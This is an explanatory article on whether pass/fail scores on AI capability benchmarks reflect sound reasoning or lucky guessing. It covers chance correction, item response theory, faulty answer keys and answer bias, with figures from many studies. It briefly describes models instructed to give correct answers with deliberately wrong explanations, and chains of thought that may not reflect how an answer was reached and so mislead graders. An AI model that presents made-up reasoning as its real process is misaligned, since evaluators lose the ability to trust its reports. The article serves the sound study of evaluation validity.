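# Do pass/fail scores on AI capability evaluations measure reasoning or guessing?

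## What a pass/fail score records and what it is taken to show

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. Most evaluations of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, resemble school exams. The model answers a set of questions, a program or a person marks the answers, and the testers publish the percentage correct. A benchmark is a set of questions that many groups reuse. Very often the marker checks only the final answer, so a model that guessed it correctly gets the same mark as one that worked it out.

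### The parts of an evaluation

Suppose a test consists of 100 short mathematical proofs, 50 valid and 50 flawed, and for each one the model must answer the question "Is this proof correct?" Each proof, together with the question, is an *item*. The *answer key* lists the right answer to every item. The model's *response* is everything it writes, perhaps a page of argument, and its *verdict* is the yes or no at the end. A *grader*, which may be a person, a few lines of code or another model, compares the verdict with the key and awards 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The *score* is the average of those marks, so a model whose verdicts match the key on 80 proofs scores 80%.

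Freiesleben (2026) points out in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that psychological tests have much the same structure as AI benchmarks. In his example, the test-taker must give the next term in the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. The answer 21 counts as an error of 0 and anything else as an error of 1, so someone who makes an addition slip and answers 20 gets the same score as someone who leaves the answer blank.

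The proof test is invented, but researchers do give models similar items. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) includes a prompt that contains somebody else's answer and the question of whether the answer and the reasoning behind it are both correct. The model may reply only "yes" or "no".

### Two meanings of "binary"

People call an evaluation "binary" in two senses, which they often confuse. In one, each question has exactly two possible answers, which makes it a *binary-answer item*. In the other, each answer earns either 1 or 0, whatever its form, which makes the result a *pass/fail score*. The proof test is binary in both senses. A school word problem with a numerical answer is binary only in its marking, because the model could write any number.

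The distinction matters because the two properties distort the score in different ways. When a question has only two possible answers, a model can pass by luck. Random guessing would get about half of the proofs right but almost none of the word problems. Pass/fail marking ignores the working on both kinds of question, so a word problem answered with two errors that cancel out still earns full marks.

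Pass/fail marking is much more common than multiple-choice questions. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. It found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, where a response counts only if it is identical to the answer key, and 40.7% used nothing else. Only 20.9% used any softer matching that allows partial credit. Multiple-choice questions appeared in 40.0% of the benchmarks, and free responses in 46.4%.

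A test item can have many possible answers but only a few plausible ones. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested models on ConceptARC, a collection of puzzles in which the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after some change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. A model could draw an enormous number of different grids, but in one puzzle the examples left only two plausible outputs, a line along the top or a line down the right side. A model that didn't know the rule for choosing between them would still be right about half the time by guessing.

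Testers also choose how much a model must get right to earn one pass. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles of this sort, with ten test grids for each rule. The best model they tested got 63.5% of the individual grids right. When a pass required all ten grids for a rule, every model passed fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

### From a score to an ability

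People naturally take a score of 80% to show that a model can tell valid proofs from flawed ones. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) observes that researchers often report benchmark results "as if they are synonymous with general model capabilities". He adds that users care less about how a system did on a particular mathematics benchmark than about whether it can do mathematics.

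Inferring the ability from the score takes more than one step. The score records that 80 verdicts matched the key. The claim that the model would also get about 80% of other such proofs right is statistical, and it requires a fair and large enough sample of proofs that the model has not seen before. With 100 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 72% to 88%. The claim that the model reaches its verdicts by checking the proofs is of a different kind. Testing 10,000 proofs would narrow the interval to less than one percentage point either side, but it would not help show whether the model follows the argument or reacts to something else on the page.

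Psychologists call the missing assumption *construct validity*, meaning that the test measures what it is meant to measure, so its score is good evidence about that thing. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a well-known benchmark of grade-school word problems, to be generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, but they are more cautious about treating the result as a measure of "logical reasoning". Of the benchmarks they reviewed, 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST wrote in 2026 that consistent practices to support the validity of AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

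Researchers disagree about how to establish construct validity, and Freiesleben contrasts three accounts. On the causal account of the psychologist Denny Borsboom, the ability must really exist in the test-taker and must cause the differences in scores. That is hard to show for a language model, and it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have an ability as an inner attribute. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask instead whether the evidence supports the particular conclusion someone wants to draw from the score. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, whose account Freiesleben prefers, define an ability by how it relates to other abilities. On their account, if the proof test measures reasoning, its scores should correlate with scores on other reasoning tasks and on tests of related abilities such as working memory, but not with measures of abilities considered separate in theory.

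These accounts differ widely but lead to the same practical worry about the proof test. If many of the 80 correct verdicts came from something other than checking proofs, the ability did not cause those verdicts, the evidence does not support the conclusion, and the score will probably diverge from other measures of reasoning once the items change.

If the next proofs come from the same source as the first hundred, a model that is right 80% of the time is useful at that rate to someone who only wants verdicts, however it reaches them. But people seldom run an evaluation to learn about more of the same items, and a method that works only because of a quirk in the test will fail on items without that quirk.

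### Routes to a correct verdict

In one flawed proof from the hundred, the fourth line divides by a quantity that could be zero, so the answer in the key is "no". A model uses *sound reasoning* if its steps follow from the question and together establish the answer. Here, it would go through the lines, find the division and recognize that the conclusion doesn't follow.

The model could also recall the answer, since the proof may be a classic fallacy that appears in the training data along with its refutation. Freiesleben notes that in such cases a test may measure memorisation instead of skill at the task.

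A model can sometimes pass with partial knowledge. It may have learned roughly that proofs of this type go wrong around division, without being able to identify where or why this one does. Or it may apply a true principle in the wrong place, as people also do. The Force Concept Inventory, a 30-question physics test for students, has a question about a car pushing a truck at constant speed. *Analyzing false positives of four questions in the Force Concept Inventory* (Yasuda, Mae and colleagues, 2018) describes students who correctly answered that the two vehicles push on each other equally hard, but gave as their reason that forces balance at constant speed. The forces are equal because of Newton's third law, and would still be equal if the car were accelerating. In one earlier set of interviews, eight in ten correct answers to this question came from this mistake.

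A model can also pass by using surface cues, which are features of the item that go along with the right answer but have no bearing on it. If whoever planted the flaws tended to add a line each time, most of the longer proofs will be flawed. Beger and colleagues describe a real case, a puzzle in which the solver had to return the colour in the middle of the grid. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which received the colours as numbers, instead looked for the values that occurred least often, sorted them and took the second smallest. This rule fitted the examples and gave the right output.

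A model may also favour one answer, a tendency known as *answer bias*. A model that answers "no" to every proof gets all 50 flawed ones right, including this one, without checking any of them. A blind guess with no preference for either answer has an even chance of being right. Researchers can correct a score for guessing, but the correction depends on assumptions about how the model guesses.

A *lucky guess* is a correct verdict for which the model had no adequate grounds. A model that habitually answers "no", or that judges a proof by its length, makes a lucky guess whenever its verdict is correct, even though neither method is random.

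### Right or wrong, sound or unsound

An answer can pass or fail, and the reasoning behind it can be sound or unsound, so there are four possible outcomes. Yasuda and colleagues use a table of these outcomes for physics students, with the medical terms "true positive" and "false positive". The table below uses made-up numbers for a model that scores 80 on the proof test.

| | Reasoning sound | Reasoning unsound |
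|---|---|---|
| **Verdict right** | 62 (true positive) | 18 (false positive: inflates the score) |
| **Verdict wrong** | 4 (false negative: deflates the score) | 16 (true negative) |

The score is the sum of the top row, 62 + 18 = 80. The number of proofs the model reasoned about soundly is the sum of the left column, 62 + 4 = 66. The score therefore overstates sound reasoning by 14 points, the 18 false positives minus the 4 false negatives. A model with 80 true positives and no false positives would have the same score.

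False negatives, in which a model's reasoning establishes the answer but the model is marked wrong, come from slips between the reasoning and the final answer, badly worded questions and mistakes in the answer key. They should be rare on yes/no questions, but they become common when the answer is laborious to write out, such as a large grid.

Some studies have filled in all four cells of the table. Beger and colleagues asked models to state the rule behind each of 480 grid answers and judged by hand whether it was the rule the puzzle's designers intended. *Assessment of the capacity of ChatGPT as a self-learning tool* covers 234 multiple-choice pharmacology questions answered by a 2023 version of ChatGPT, and its author checked each rationale for scientific accuracy. The figures below are percentages of all items. Those for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, come from multiplying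 the published rates, and a few responses that Beger's team could not classify fall outside the four cells.

| Test | Right, sound | Right, unsound | Wrong, sound | Wrong, unsound | Score | Sound overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, grids as text (Beger and colleagues) | 55.0 | 20.6 | 2.3 | 21.5 | 75.6 | 57.3 |
| o3, grids as images (Beger and colleagues) | 20.4 | 8.8 | 19.5 | 45.4 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
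| ChatGPT, pharmacology (*Assessment of the capacity of ChatGPT*) | 73.5 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 19.7 | 76.1 | 77.8 |

The score overstated o3's grasp of the intended rules by 18 points when the puzzle grids were given as text. When the same puzzles were given as images, the score understated that grasp by 11 points, because o3 often found the rule but then failed to produce the correct grid. In pharmacology, errors in the two directions nearly cancelled out, so the total was about right even though 16 individual marks were misleading.

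How well a score reflects sound reasoning depends on what counts as sound. Beger and colleagues do not consider an unintended rule wrong if it fits all the examples, but they object that it misses the abstraction the puzzle was meant to test. If any rule that fits the examples counts as sound, o3's reasoning on the text version was sound in about 86% of cases, so its score of 75.6% is an underestimate. Proofs leave less room for disagreement because a step either follows or does not, but a grader must still decide whether a vague remark about "the division" counts as finding the flaw.

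When people answer correctly, it is sometimes safe to assume that they reasoned correctly. In *Guessing right*, Braun, Borrmann and colleagues (2019) had medical students diagnose virtual patients and explain each diagnosis. Of 1,135 correct diagnoses, 92% had a correct explanation, 7% had an incorrect one, and 1% were guesses. The last figure is surely a minimum, because it includes only guesses that students admitted to. The students also had to name a disease, which is harder to guess than a yes-or-no answer.

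### Written reasoning and the process behind it

Graders need to see a model's reasoning to sort responses into these cells, but they have only text. In *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), an essay on the dispute over whether models reason at all, John Pavlus describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that logically follow from each other. Current models write a "chain of thought" before the answer, which looks like such steps but may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. A model could settle on "no" because the proof is long and then write a plausible paragraph about line four, which can mislead a grader.

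A model can give a correct answer with a wrong explanation when told to. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* includes a test in which the prompt tells a model to do this and to present the wrong explanation as if it were right.

Beger and colleagues checked whether each model's stated rule matched the grid it drew, and found a match in over 90% of the cases they examined. They take this as evidence that the stated rules are a reasonable proxy for how the models solved the puzzles, though not a guarantee. The rule and grid would also match if the model had found the grid some other way and fitted a rule to it afterwards. A stated rule also may not describe a method the model uses consistently. When the team ran 48 of the puzzles three times, each model's rule fell into the same category on all three runs in only 54% to 56% of cases.

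## How blind guessing raises a score

Someone flipping a coin would get about half of the 100 proofs right, so some of a model's correct answers on yes/no items may come from guessing. Simple algebra gives an estimate of how many.

### Knowing or guessing

Suppose a model knows the answers to some items and guesses blindly on the rest. Let K be the share it knows, and let c be the *chance rate*, the score expected from someone who knows nothing. The chance rate is 1/2 for yes/no items and 1/4 for questions with four options. The model gets every known item right and a fraction c of the others, so its accuracy a is

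a = K + (1 − K)c

Solving for K gives

K = (a − c)/(1 − c)

This is the *chance-corrected score*, which is 0 for a model that scores at the chance rate and 1 for a perfect model. Lucky guesses make up (1 − K)c of all items and (1 − K)c/a of the correct answers.

For the model that scored 80% on the proof test, K = (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. On this account, it answered 60 questions without guessing and guessed on the other 40, getting 20 of those right. So 20 of its 80 correct answers were lucky guesses.

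Luck accounts for a smaller share of correct answers as accuracy and the number of options increase. Each cell of the table below gives K, followed by that share.

| Accuracy | Yes/no items | Four options | Ten options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% / 67% | 47% / 22% | 56% / 7% |
| 80% | 60% / 25% | 73% / 8% | 78% / 3% |
| 90% | 80% / 11% | 87% / 4% | 89% / 1% |

A weak model can get most of its correct answers on a hard test by luck, even when each question has four options. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, applied the know-or-guess model to GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Gemma-3-12B, a fairly small open model from Google, got 38.6% right, excluding responses that matched none of the options. K, the share of questions it could answer without guessing, is therefore (0.386 − 0.25)/0.75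 = 0.181, which means 53% of its correct answers were lucky guesses.

### Right minus wrong

Examiners use an older version of this correction. On a test with k options per question, they take the number of right answers and subtract the number of wrong answers divided by k − 1. A blind guesser gets, on average, one question right for every k − 1 wrong, so if every wrong answer is a failed guess, this division gives the expected number of successful guesses.

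The proof test gives 80 − 20/1 = 60. For Gemma-3-12B, each 100 questions give 38.6 − 61.4/3 = 18.1. These match the earlier values of K because the formulas are the same. Putting c = 1/k into the expression for K gives

K = (a − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k) = (ka − 1)/(k − 1) = a − (1 − a)/(k − 1)

which is the share right minus the share wrong divided by k − 1.

The two versions disagree only when the test-taker leaves blanks. Someone who answers 60 proofs correctly and skips the other 40 scores 60 under the examiners' formula, because there are no wrong answers to subtract. Counting the blanks as errors would give an accuracy of 60% and a K of 20%. Announcing the penalty beforehand also changes how often people guess. Many AI tests don't allow blanks. In the leaderboard data that Kearns analysed, the software took whichever option letter the model gave the highest probability, so every model answered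 every question.

The correction matters most when testers combine or compare items with different chance rates. In Kearns's data from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, eight of the 19 subtasks have two options, while an object-counting task has 19 options. A score of 55% would mean a K of 10% on a two-option subtask and 52.5% on object counting.

Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, applied this kind of correction to four of the six benchmarks on the second version of its public leaderboard. In *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, Federiakin (2025) compared the raw and corrected results of 1,543 models. He combined the six benchmarks into one estimate of general ability and calculated its reliability on a scale from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). The reliability was 0.579 with raw scores and 0.789 with corrected scores, and he concluded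 that the correction had reduced random noise.

That explanation is doubtful. When all items have the same chance rate, the correction only rescales the scores linearly, which can't remove noise. In Federiakin's results, GPQA's correlation with general ability fell from 0.845 to 0.634 after the correction. He had also converted the scores to log-odds, which stretches values near zero. The corrected benchmarks therefore varied more and had more weight in the total, which probably explains much of the gain.

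### A limit on spotting lucky answers

K is an estimate of how many answers were lucky. To find out which ones, a tester might try a confidence signal, a number computed from the model's output that should be higher when the answer is right. A common one is how often the model's answers agree when it is asked the same question several times.

Researchers usually grade such signals by AUROC, the probability that the signal is higher for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless signal gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

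Althoubi shows that guessing puts a ceiling on this figure. A fraction K/a of the correct answers came from knowledge, and an ideal signal would rank all of these above every wrong answer. The others were lucky guesses. When the model guessed, nothing in its output could distinguish a guess that happened to be right from one that happened to be wrong, so for these the signal does no better than a coin flip. The best possible AUROC is therefore

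K/a + ½(1 − K)c/a

or, more simply, 1 minus half the lucky share. For the model with 80% on the proof test, the ceiling is 1 − 0.25/2 = 0.875.

The table gives Althoubi's results on GPQA-Diamond for four of the study's eight set-ups, with agreement across eight attempts as the signal. Qwen3-32B is an open model whose written reasoning can be switched on or off. The formulas above give the known and lucky shares from the accuracies.

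| Model | Accuracy | Known (K) | Lucky share of correct answers | Ceiling | Observed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 38.6% | 18% | 53% | 0.735 | 0.605 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 48.1% | 31% | 36% | 0.820 | 0.668 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 57.4% | 43% | 25% | 0.876 | 0.772 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 69.5% | 59% | 15% | 0.927 | 0.773 |

No signal could have scored an AUROC above 0.735, so an observed 0.605 is less poor than it looks. Althoubi checked sixteen combinations of model and multiple-choice benchmark, and the observed value was below the ceiling in all of them, by at least 0.094. This fits the know-or-guess model but is a weak test of it, because a signal can fall short of the ceiling for many reasons other than guessing.

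### Guessing item by item

The know-or-guess model treats all items alike, though some proofs are much harder to check than others. Psychologists deal with this through *item response theory*, which gives each item its own curve for how the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. In the three-parameter version, a test-taker of ability θ answers correctly with probability

P = c + (1 − c)/(1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

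Here β is the item's difficulty. The discrimination, α, sets how steeply the curve rises around that difficulty. The guessing parameter, c, is the level at which the curve flattens for the weakest test-takers. On a four-option item with c = 0.25, someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5% chance of being right.

This is the know-or-guess equation with the fixed share K replaced by the probability of knowing this particular item, 1/(1 + e^(−α(θ − β))), which grows with ability.

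Researchers have recently applied these curves to AI benchmarks, treating c in different ways. To relate scores on BIG-Bench Hard to model size, Kearns replaced ability with the logarithm of the number of parameters. He set c to one divided by the number of answer options. Without c, the curve would predict scores near zero for the smallest models, although even random answers would score higher.

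In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) estimated c from the answers of 114 models to almost 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. To place the models on a common ability scale, they first fixed c at 1/2 or 1/4, depending on the number of options. They then refitted each item separately, letting c take any value from 0 to 1. The estimate of c can fall below the chance rate when a wrong option is so attractive that weak models choose it more often than they would by guessing.

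Such estimates are unreliable, because only weak models' answers to hard items carry much information about c. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Every Wrong Answer Counts* that guessing parameters are usually "poorly identified", meaning that quite different values fit the data about equally well. The parameter also adds little when the aim is only to predict marks. In their data from 189 models and 31,554 items, a two-parameter curve without guessing correctly predicted 81.6% of held-out right/wrong outcomes, and adding the guessing parameter raised this to 82.3%.

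Some researchers leave guessing out of the curve they fit to scores. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, fitted a two-parameter curve to MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions across academic subjects, to put models with only right/wrong marks on the same scale as models that also report a probability for the correct option. On their curve, the expected mark of a sufficiently weak model approaches 0, although a blind guesser would get 25%. That may do little harm when comparing reasonably strong models, but it describes weak ones poorly.

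### Wrong answer keys

Mistakes in the answer key limit how high a model can score, even though guessing puts a floor under its score. If 5 of the 100 keys on the proof test are wrong, a model that judges every proof correctly scores 95%. Correcting for chance lowers this to a K of 90%, because the formula treats the 5 apparent errors as failed guesses and subtracts 5 of the correct answers as lucky guesses.

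Land and Bikel look for mislabelled items with a fourth parameter, the highest probability of matching the key that even an arbitrarily strong model could reach. For a sound item, this should be close to 1. When the key is wrong, stronger models match it less often than weaker ones, and a curve with an upper limit of 0 fits the answers better than one with an upper limit of 1. Land and Bikel ranked the items by this difference in fit, and GPT-5.4, using the assessments of several strong models, classified 95% of the top 200 as mislabelled. The method and the check on it therefore both rely partly on agreement among strong models.

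Human experts have found similar errors in MMLU. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 MMLU items to 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 items, all 12 models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. The key was wrong in all 63 cases that the researchers could resolve. Looking for such unanimous disagreement would have caught only 34 of 85 faulty keys that an earlier expert review had corrected.

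### Short tests and repeated tries

The formula for K uses the expected number of lucky guesses, but the actual number on any one test may be higher or lower. The number of heads in 100 coin flips has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. The binomial distribution gives a 2.8% chance of 60 or more heads, so about one coin flipper in 35 would score at least 60% on the proof test. With 20 coin flippers, there is a 44% chance that at least one would score that high.

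Blind guessing is more likely to produce a high score on a short test than on a long one. A coin flipper has a 25% chance of scoring 60% or more on 20 yes/no items, but a negligible chance on 1,000.

Correcting for guessing also increases the uncertainty, because dividing by 1 − c enlarges the error. For the model that scored 80% on the proof test, the 95% interval of 72% to 88% becomes 44% to 76%, which is twice as wide. With four-option items, the interval would widen by only a third.

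Blind guessing raises a score much more if the model gets several tries at each item and passes when any of them is right. A model that flips a coin on a yes/no item fails only if every try is wrong. With four tries, the chance of failing is (1/2)⁴ = 1/16, so the model passes about 94% of the items. In general, n independent tries raise the chance of passing by guessing from c to 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ. Four tries raise it from 25% to 68% on four-option items and from 10% to 34% on ten-option items.

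A tester could put this new chance rate into the formula for K, but there would be little room between chance and a perfect score. A model that passed 95% of yes/no items in four tries would have a K of (0.95 − 0.9375)/0.0625 = 20%, and two or three more lucky items in a hundred would raise K to 52% or 68%. The rule is far less harmful where blind guesses almost never succeed. If the chance rate is 1 in 1,000, four tries raise it only to about 4 in 1,000.

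The calculation assumes that each try is an independent guess, but language models tend to repeat their answers. Althoubi ran every question eight times and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. Independent random picks among the three wrong options on GPQA-Diamond would match a third of the time. Gemma-3-12B's wrong answers matched 62% of the time, and Qwen3-8B's matched 65% of the time with reasoning off and 77% with it on. Turning reasoning on raised the match rate in all ten of Althoubi's comparisons within the same model.

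A model that always repeats its first guess gains nothing from extra tries and would pass only 50% of yes/no items. After four tries, a real model that knows nothing should therefore pass somewhere between 50% and 94% of them. A tester who assumed 94% would probably correct too much for guessing.

### Where the assumptions fail

Repeated wrong answers also suggest that LLMs may not be guessing blindly. Fei and colleagues built a statistical model in which each LLM has its own preference for certain answer positions, such as B, and its own fallback pattern that takes over as items become too hard. Removing either feature made the predictions slightly worse, so these habits seem to be real, though they have little effect on the average prediction.

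Favoring one answer position doesn't necessarily invalidate the correction for guessing. If the test designers spread the right answers evenly and at random over four positions, a model that picks B whenever it doesn't know will still get about a quarter of those questions right. The formula requires only that guesses are unrelated to the answer key. That condition fails if the key is uneven and the model favors certain positions, or if the model uses the content of the question to guess.

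Partial knowledge is the most common example of the latter. A model that can always rule out two of the four options but must guess between the other two will score 50%. The formula gives it a K of 33%, though it fully knows none of the answers. Fei and colleagues give a real item where the answer is "the Sun" and models with some understanding tend to choose "Saturn". Pass/fail marking treats that choice like any other error.

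Fei and colleagues also found that recording which wrong option a model preferred about doubled, on average, the statistical information that each item gave about the model's ability. If models either knew the answer or guessed blindly, recording this preference would have added nothing. This is strong evidence against the know-or-guess model as a literal description, at least for quick answers. The researchers read the preferences from the first word of the response, with no written reasoning before it, and a model that works through the problem may behave differently.

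Althoubi acknowledges the simplification and argues that partial knowledge only makes the true K lower than the formula's value. But firm misconceptions make it higher. A model may understand 80 of the proofs and be confidently wrong about the other 20. It never guesses, so its K should be 80%, yet the formula gives 60%, as if 20 of its correct answers were lucky guesses.

A score of 80% on 100 yes/no items can come from very different models. One knows 80 answers and has misconceptions about the other 20. Another knows 60 and guesses on 40. A third knows none, but its hunches about the proofs are right four times in five. All three get a chance-corrected score of 60%. The correction is useful for comparing tests with different chance rates and for showing that 55% on yes/no items is only slightly better than chance. It is less reliable as a count of what a model knows, and it can't identify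 which answers were lucky.

When a blind guess is very unlikely to be right, the formula also has no effect on correct answers that come from bad reasoning. A randomly filled grid almost never solves a ConceptARC puzzle, so the formula doesn't change o3's score there, even though o3 reached some of its correct grids by unintended rules.

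## Yes/no verdicts without the right reason

The correction for guessing fails when one answer is right more often than the other and the model favours it. If 90 of the 100 proofs were valid, a model that answered "yes" every time would score 90% without checking any of them, and the correction would reduce this only to 80%.

### When most of the answers are "true"

*Unstable Intelligence* (Cicek, Ulu and colleagues, 2025), a Washington State University study, tested ChatGPT on 719 hypotheses from 127 recent articles in marketing and management journals. It asked ChatGPT ten times, with the same prompt, whether each hypothesis was true or false, and compared the answers with the articles' findings. GPT-3.5 agreed with the articles 76.5% of the time in 2024, and GPT-5 mini agreed 80% of the time in 2025. On hypotheses that the articles' own data had failed to support, they agreed only 13.6%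 and 16.4% of the time, respectively.

Correcting the 80% score for a 50% chance of guessing right gives 60%, which the researchers present as the model's effective accuracy. SciTechDaily reported that ChatGPT was "only about 60% better than chance". Both descriptions overstate the model's performance, because most of the hypotheses were true and answering "true" every time would have scored above 50%.

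The two accuracy figures for 2025 show how many, at a minimum. Let p be the share of supported hypotheses and s the model's accuracy on them. Then

0.80 = ps + 0.164(1 − p)

Since s can't exceed 1, p, the share of supported hypotheses, must be at least (0.80 − 0.164)/(1 − 0.164) = 0.761. Someone who answered "true" 719 times without reading anything would have scored at least 76%. ChatGPT beat that by at most four points, and did worse if more than 80% of the hypotheses were supported. Correcting its score for guessing with a baseline of 76.1% instead of 50% gives about 16% instead of 60%.

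The researchers describe their 60% as Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two sets of answers. But kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance from how often each answer was given, which here is at least 74%, rather than a fixed 50%. Kappa therefore can't have been above about 0.23.

ChatGPT's errors don't look like random guesses. In 2025 it was wrong on all ten tries for 13.9% of the hypotheses, and these account for about 70% of its wrong replies. Random guessing would be wrong all ten times on only about 0.1% of hypotheses. SciTechDaily reported that the model was consistent in about 73% of cases, but that figure counts only the hypotheses it got right every time. If those it got wrong every time are included, it gave the same answer on all ten tries for 86.8%.

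Leaning towards "true" was less clearly a failure of reasoning. A Washington State University press release, *AI gets a D*, claims that reducing such evidence to a true-or-false answer "requires reasoning". But the researchers gave ChatGPT only the hypotheses, not the data, and at least three in four had been supported, so a well-informed person would lean towards "true" as well. Cicek and colleagues also acknowledge that an unsupported hypothesis isn't necessarily false. Their results are good evidence that the model could hardly tell supported hypotheses from unsupported ones, but perhaps nobody could have done so reliably from the wording alone.

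### Scores that a constant answer can't raise

Testers can cancel the advantage of guessing the more common answer by using *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy on items where "yes" is right and the accuracy on items where "no" is right. A model that always gives the same answer gets 100% on one kind of item and 0% on the other, so its balanced accuracy is 50% however many items there are of each kind. ChatGPT's balanced accuracy in 2025 was at most (100% + 16.4%)/2 = 58.2%.

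A stricter test could pair each valid proof with a twin that is identical except for one planted flaw, and count the pair as correct only if the model judges both proofs correctly. A model that always gives the same verdict would get no pairs right, and one that flips a coin would get a quarter of them right (½ × ½). A model that judges proofs by their length would also get none right if the twins are equally long. A model that understood 60% of the pairs and flipped coins on the rest would get 80% of the individual proofs right but only 70% of the pairs.

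Winning a pair requires both a correct "yes" and a correct "no", so a model's share of pairs won cannot exceed the lower of its accuracies on valid and flawed proofs. A model that is right on 95% of the valid proofs and 30% of the flawed ones can win at most 30% of the pairs.

### Twenty-nine models on "probably" and "might"

In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) use that lower accuracy as a score, the *competence floor*. A model that always gives the same answer has a floor of 0, one that flips a coin has 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. They chose it over the average of the two accuracies because an average can look respectable when a model is almost perfect on one answer and hopeless on the other.

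Their 14,320 prompts test simple inferences with words such as "probably", "might" and "must". For example, "Savir will probably be at the party" implies that he might be there, but "Savir might be at the party" doesn't imply that he probably will be. Changing "Is it true that...?" to "Is it false that...?" reverses the right answer, so "yes" and "no" are each correct for some valid inferences and some invalid ones. Hasan and colleagues took the first word of each reply as the verdict and switched off written reasoning where possible. The results therefore describe quick answers and may not hold when the same models work through a problem.

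Only nine of the 29 models had a floor above 0.5. The table shows three of those nine and three others. Balanced accuracy is the average of the published figures for the four combinations of valid or invalid inference and plain or negated question.

| Model | Raw accuracy | When "yes" is right | When "no" is right | Balanced accuracy | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 81.8% | 67.5% | 87.1% | 77.3% | 0.675 |
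| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 75.1% | 74.3% | 64.2% | 69.2% | 0.642 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 75.6% | 57.0% | 81.6% | 69.3% | 0.570 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (OpenAI) | 65.6% | 45.5% | 79.9% | 62.7% | 0.455 |
| Granite 3.2 8B (IBM) | 60.7% | 28.7% | 88.6% | 58.7% | 0.287 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (Alibaba) | 54.8% | 93.8% | 9.5% | 51.6% | 0.095 |

Qwen3 0.6B answers "yes" to nearly everything, while Granite mostly answers "no". Their raw accuracies are only six points apart and don't show this difference.

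A model with a floor below 0.5 isn't necessarily guessing. GPT-5.4 mini's floor is below 0.5, but its balanced accuracy is 62.7%, clearly better than chance. Of the 29 models, 23 beat chance on balanced accuracy, though several only just. The floor measures whether a user can rely on both a model's yes and its no answers, which is a harder test than beating chance.

Not every low floor is due to answer bias. When the question was not negated, Gemma 4 31B got about 98% of both the valid and the invalid inferences right. When the question was negated, it got only 37% of the invalid inferences right, which looks like trouble with negation. Negation isn't the main cause of low floors for most of the other models. Leaving out the negated questions raises the number of models with a floor above 0.5 only from nine to ten, and the most biased models still have the lowest floors.

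### Verdicts that change with the wording

Hasan and colleagues also compared two ways of negating the same question, "Is it incorrect that...?" and "Is it not correct that...?", along with a similar pair using "valid". Across all models, accuracy was 52.3% with the first wording and 33.6% with the second. Gemma 4 12B had the largest drop, from 77.6% to 13.7%, as its share of "yes" answers rose from 10% to 76%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 17.5%.

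These gaps probably overstate the models' confusion. In ordinary English, "Is it not correct that...?" often invites the listener to agree, an ambiguity that Hasan and colleagues acknowledge. A model that guessed would score about 50%, so a score of 13.7% means that the model mostly gave the opposite of the answer in the key, as it would if it took the question as a request for confirmation.

Another of their comparisons involves no negation. If two things are each probable, it doesn't follow that both will probably happen. For example, two independent events with a 60% chance each occur together only 36% of the time. Qwen3 14B rejected this inference every time when it concerned two people at the same activity, but only 4% of the time when it concerned one person doing two things, such as attending an event and giving a presentation. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rejection rate fell from 96.5% to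 56.5%.

The logical form is the same in both versions, so the change suggests that the models respond to something other than the form. But the second version is flawed, because someone who gives a presentation at an event also attends it, so if the presentation is probable, the combination is too. A model that used this everyday knowledge would answer "yes" and be marked wrong.

A model can also give a wrong verdict even when it contains the information needed for the right one. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a proposed answer was correct, then asked again with the question negated or with the meanings of "yes" and "no" swapped. They also trained a simple predictor to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing a reply. They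 then removed the part of the predictor that varied with the wording of the instruction.

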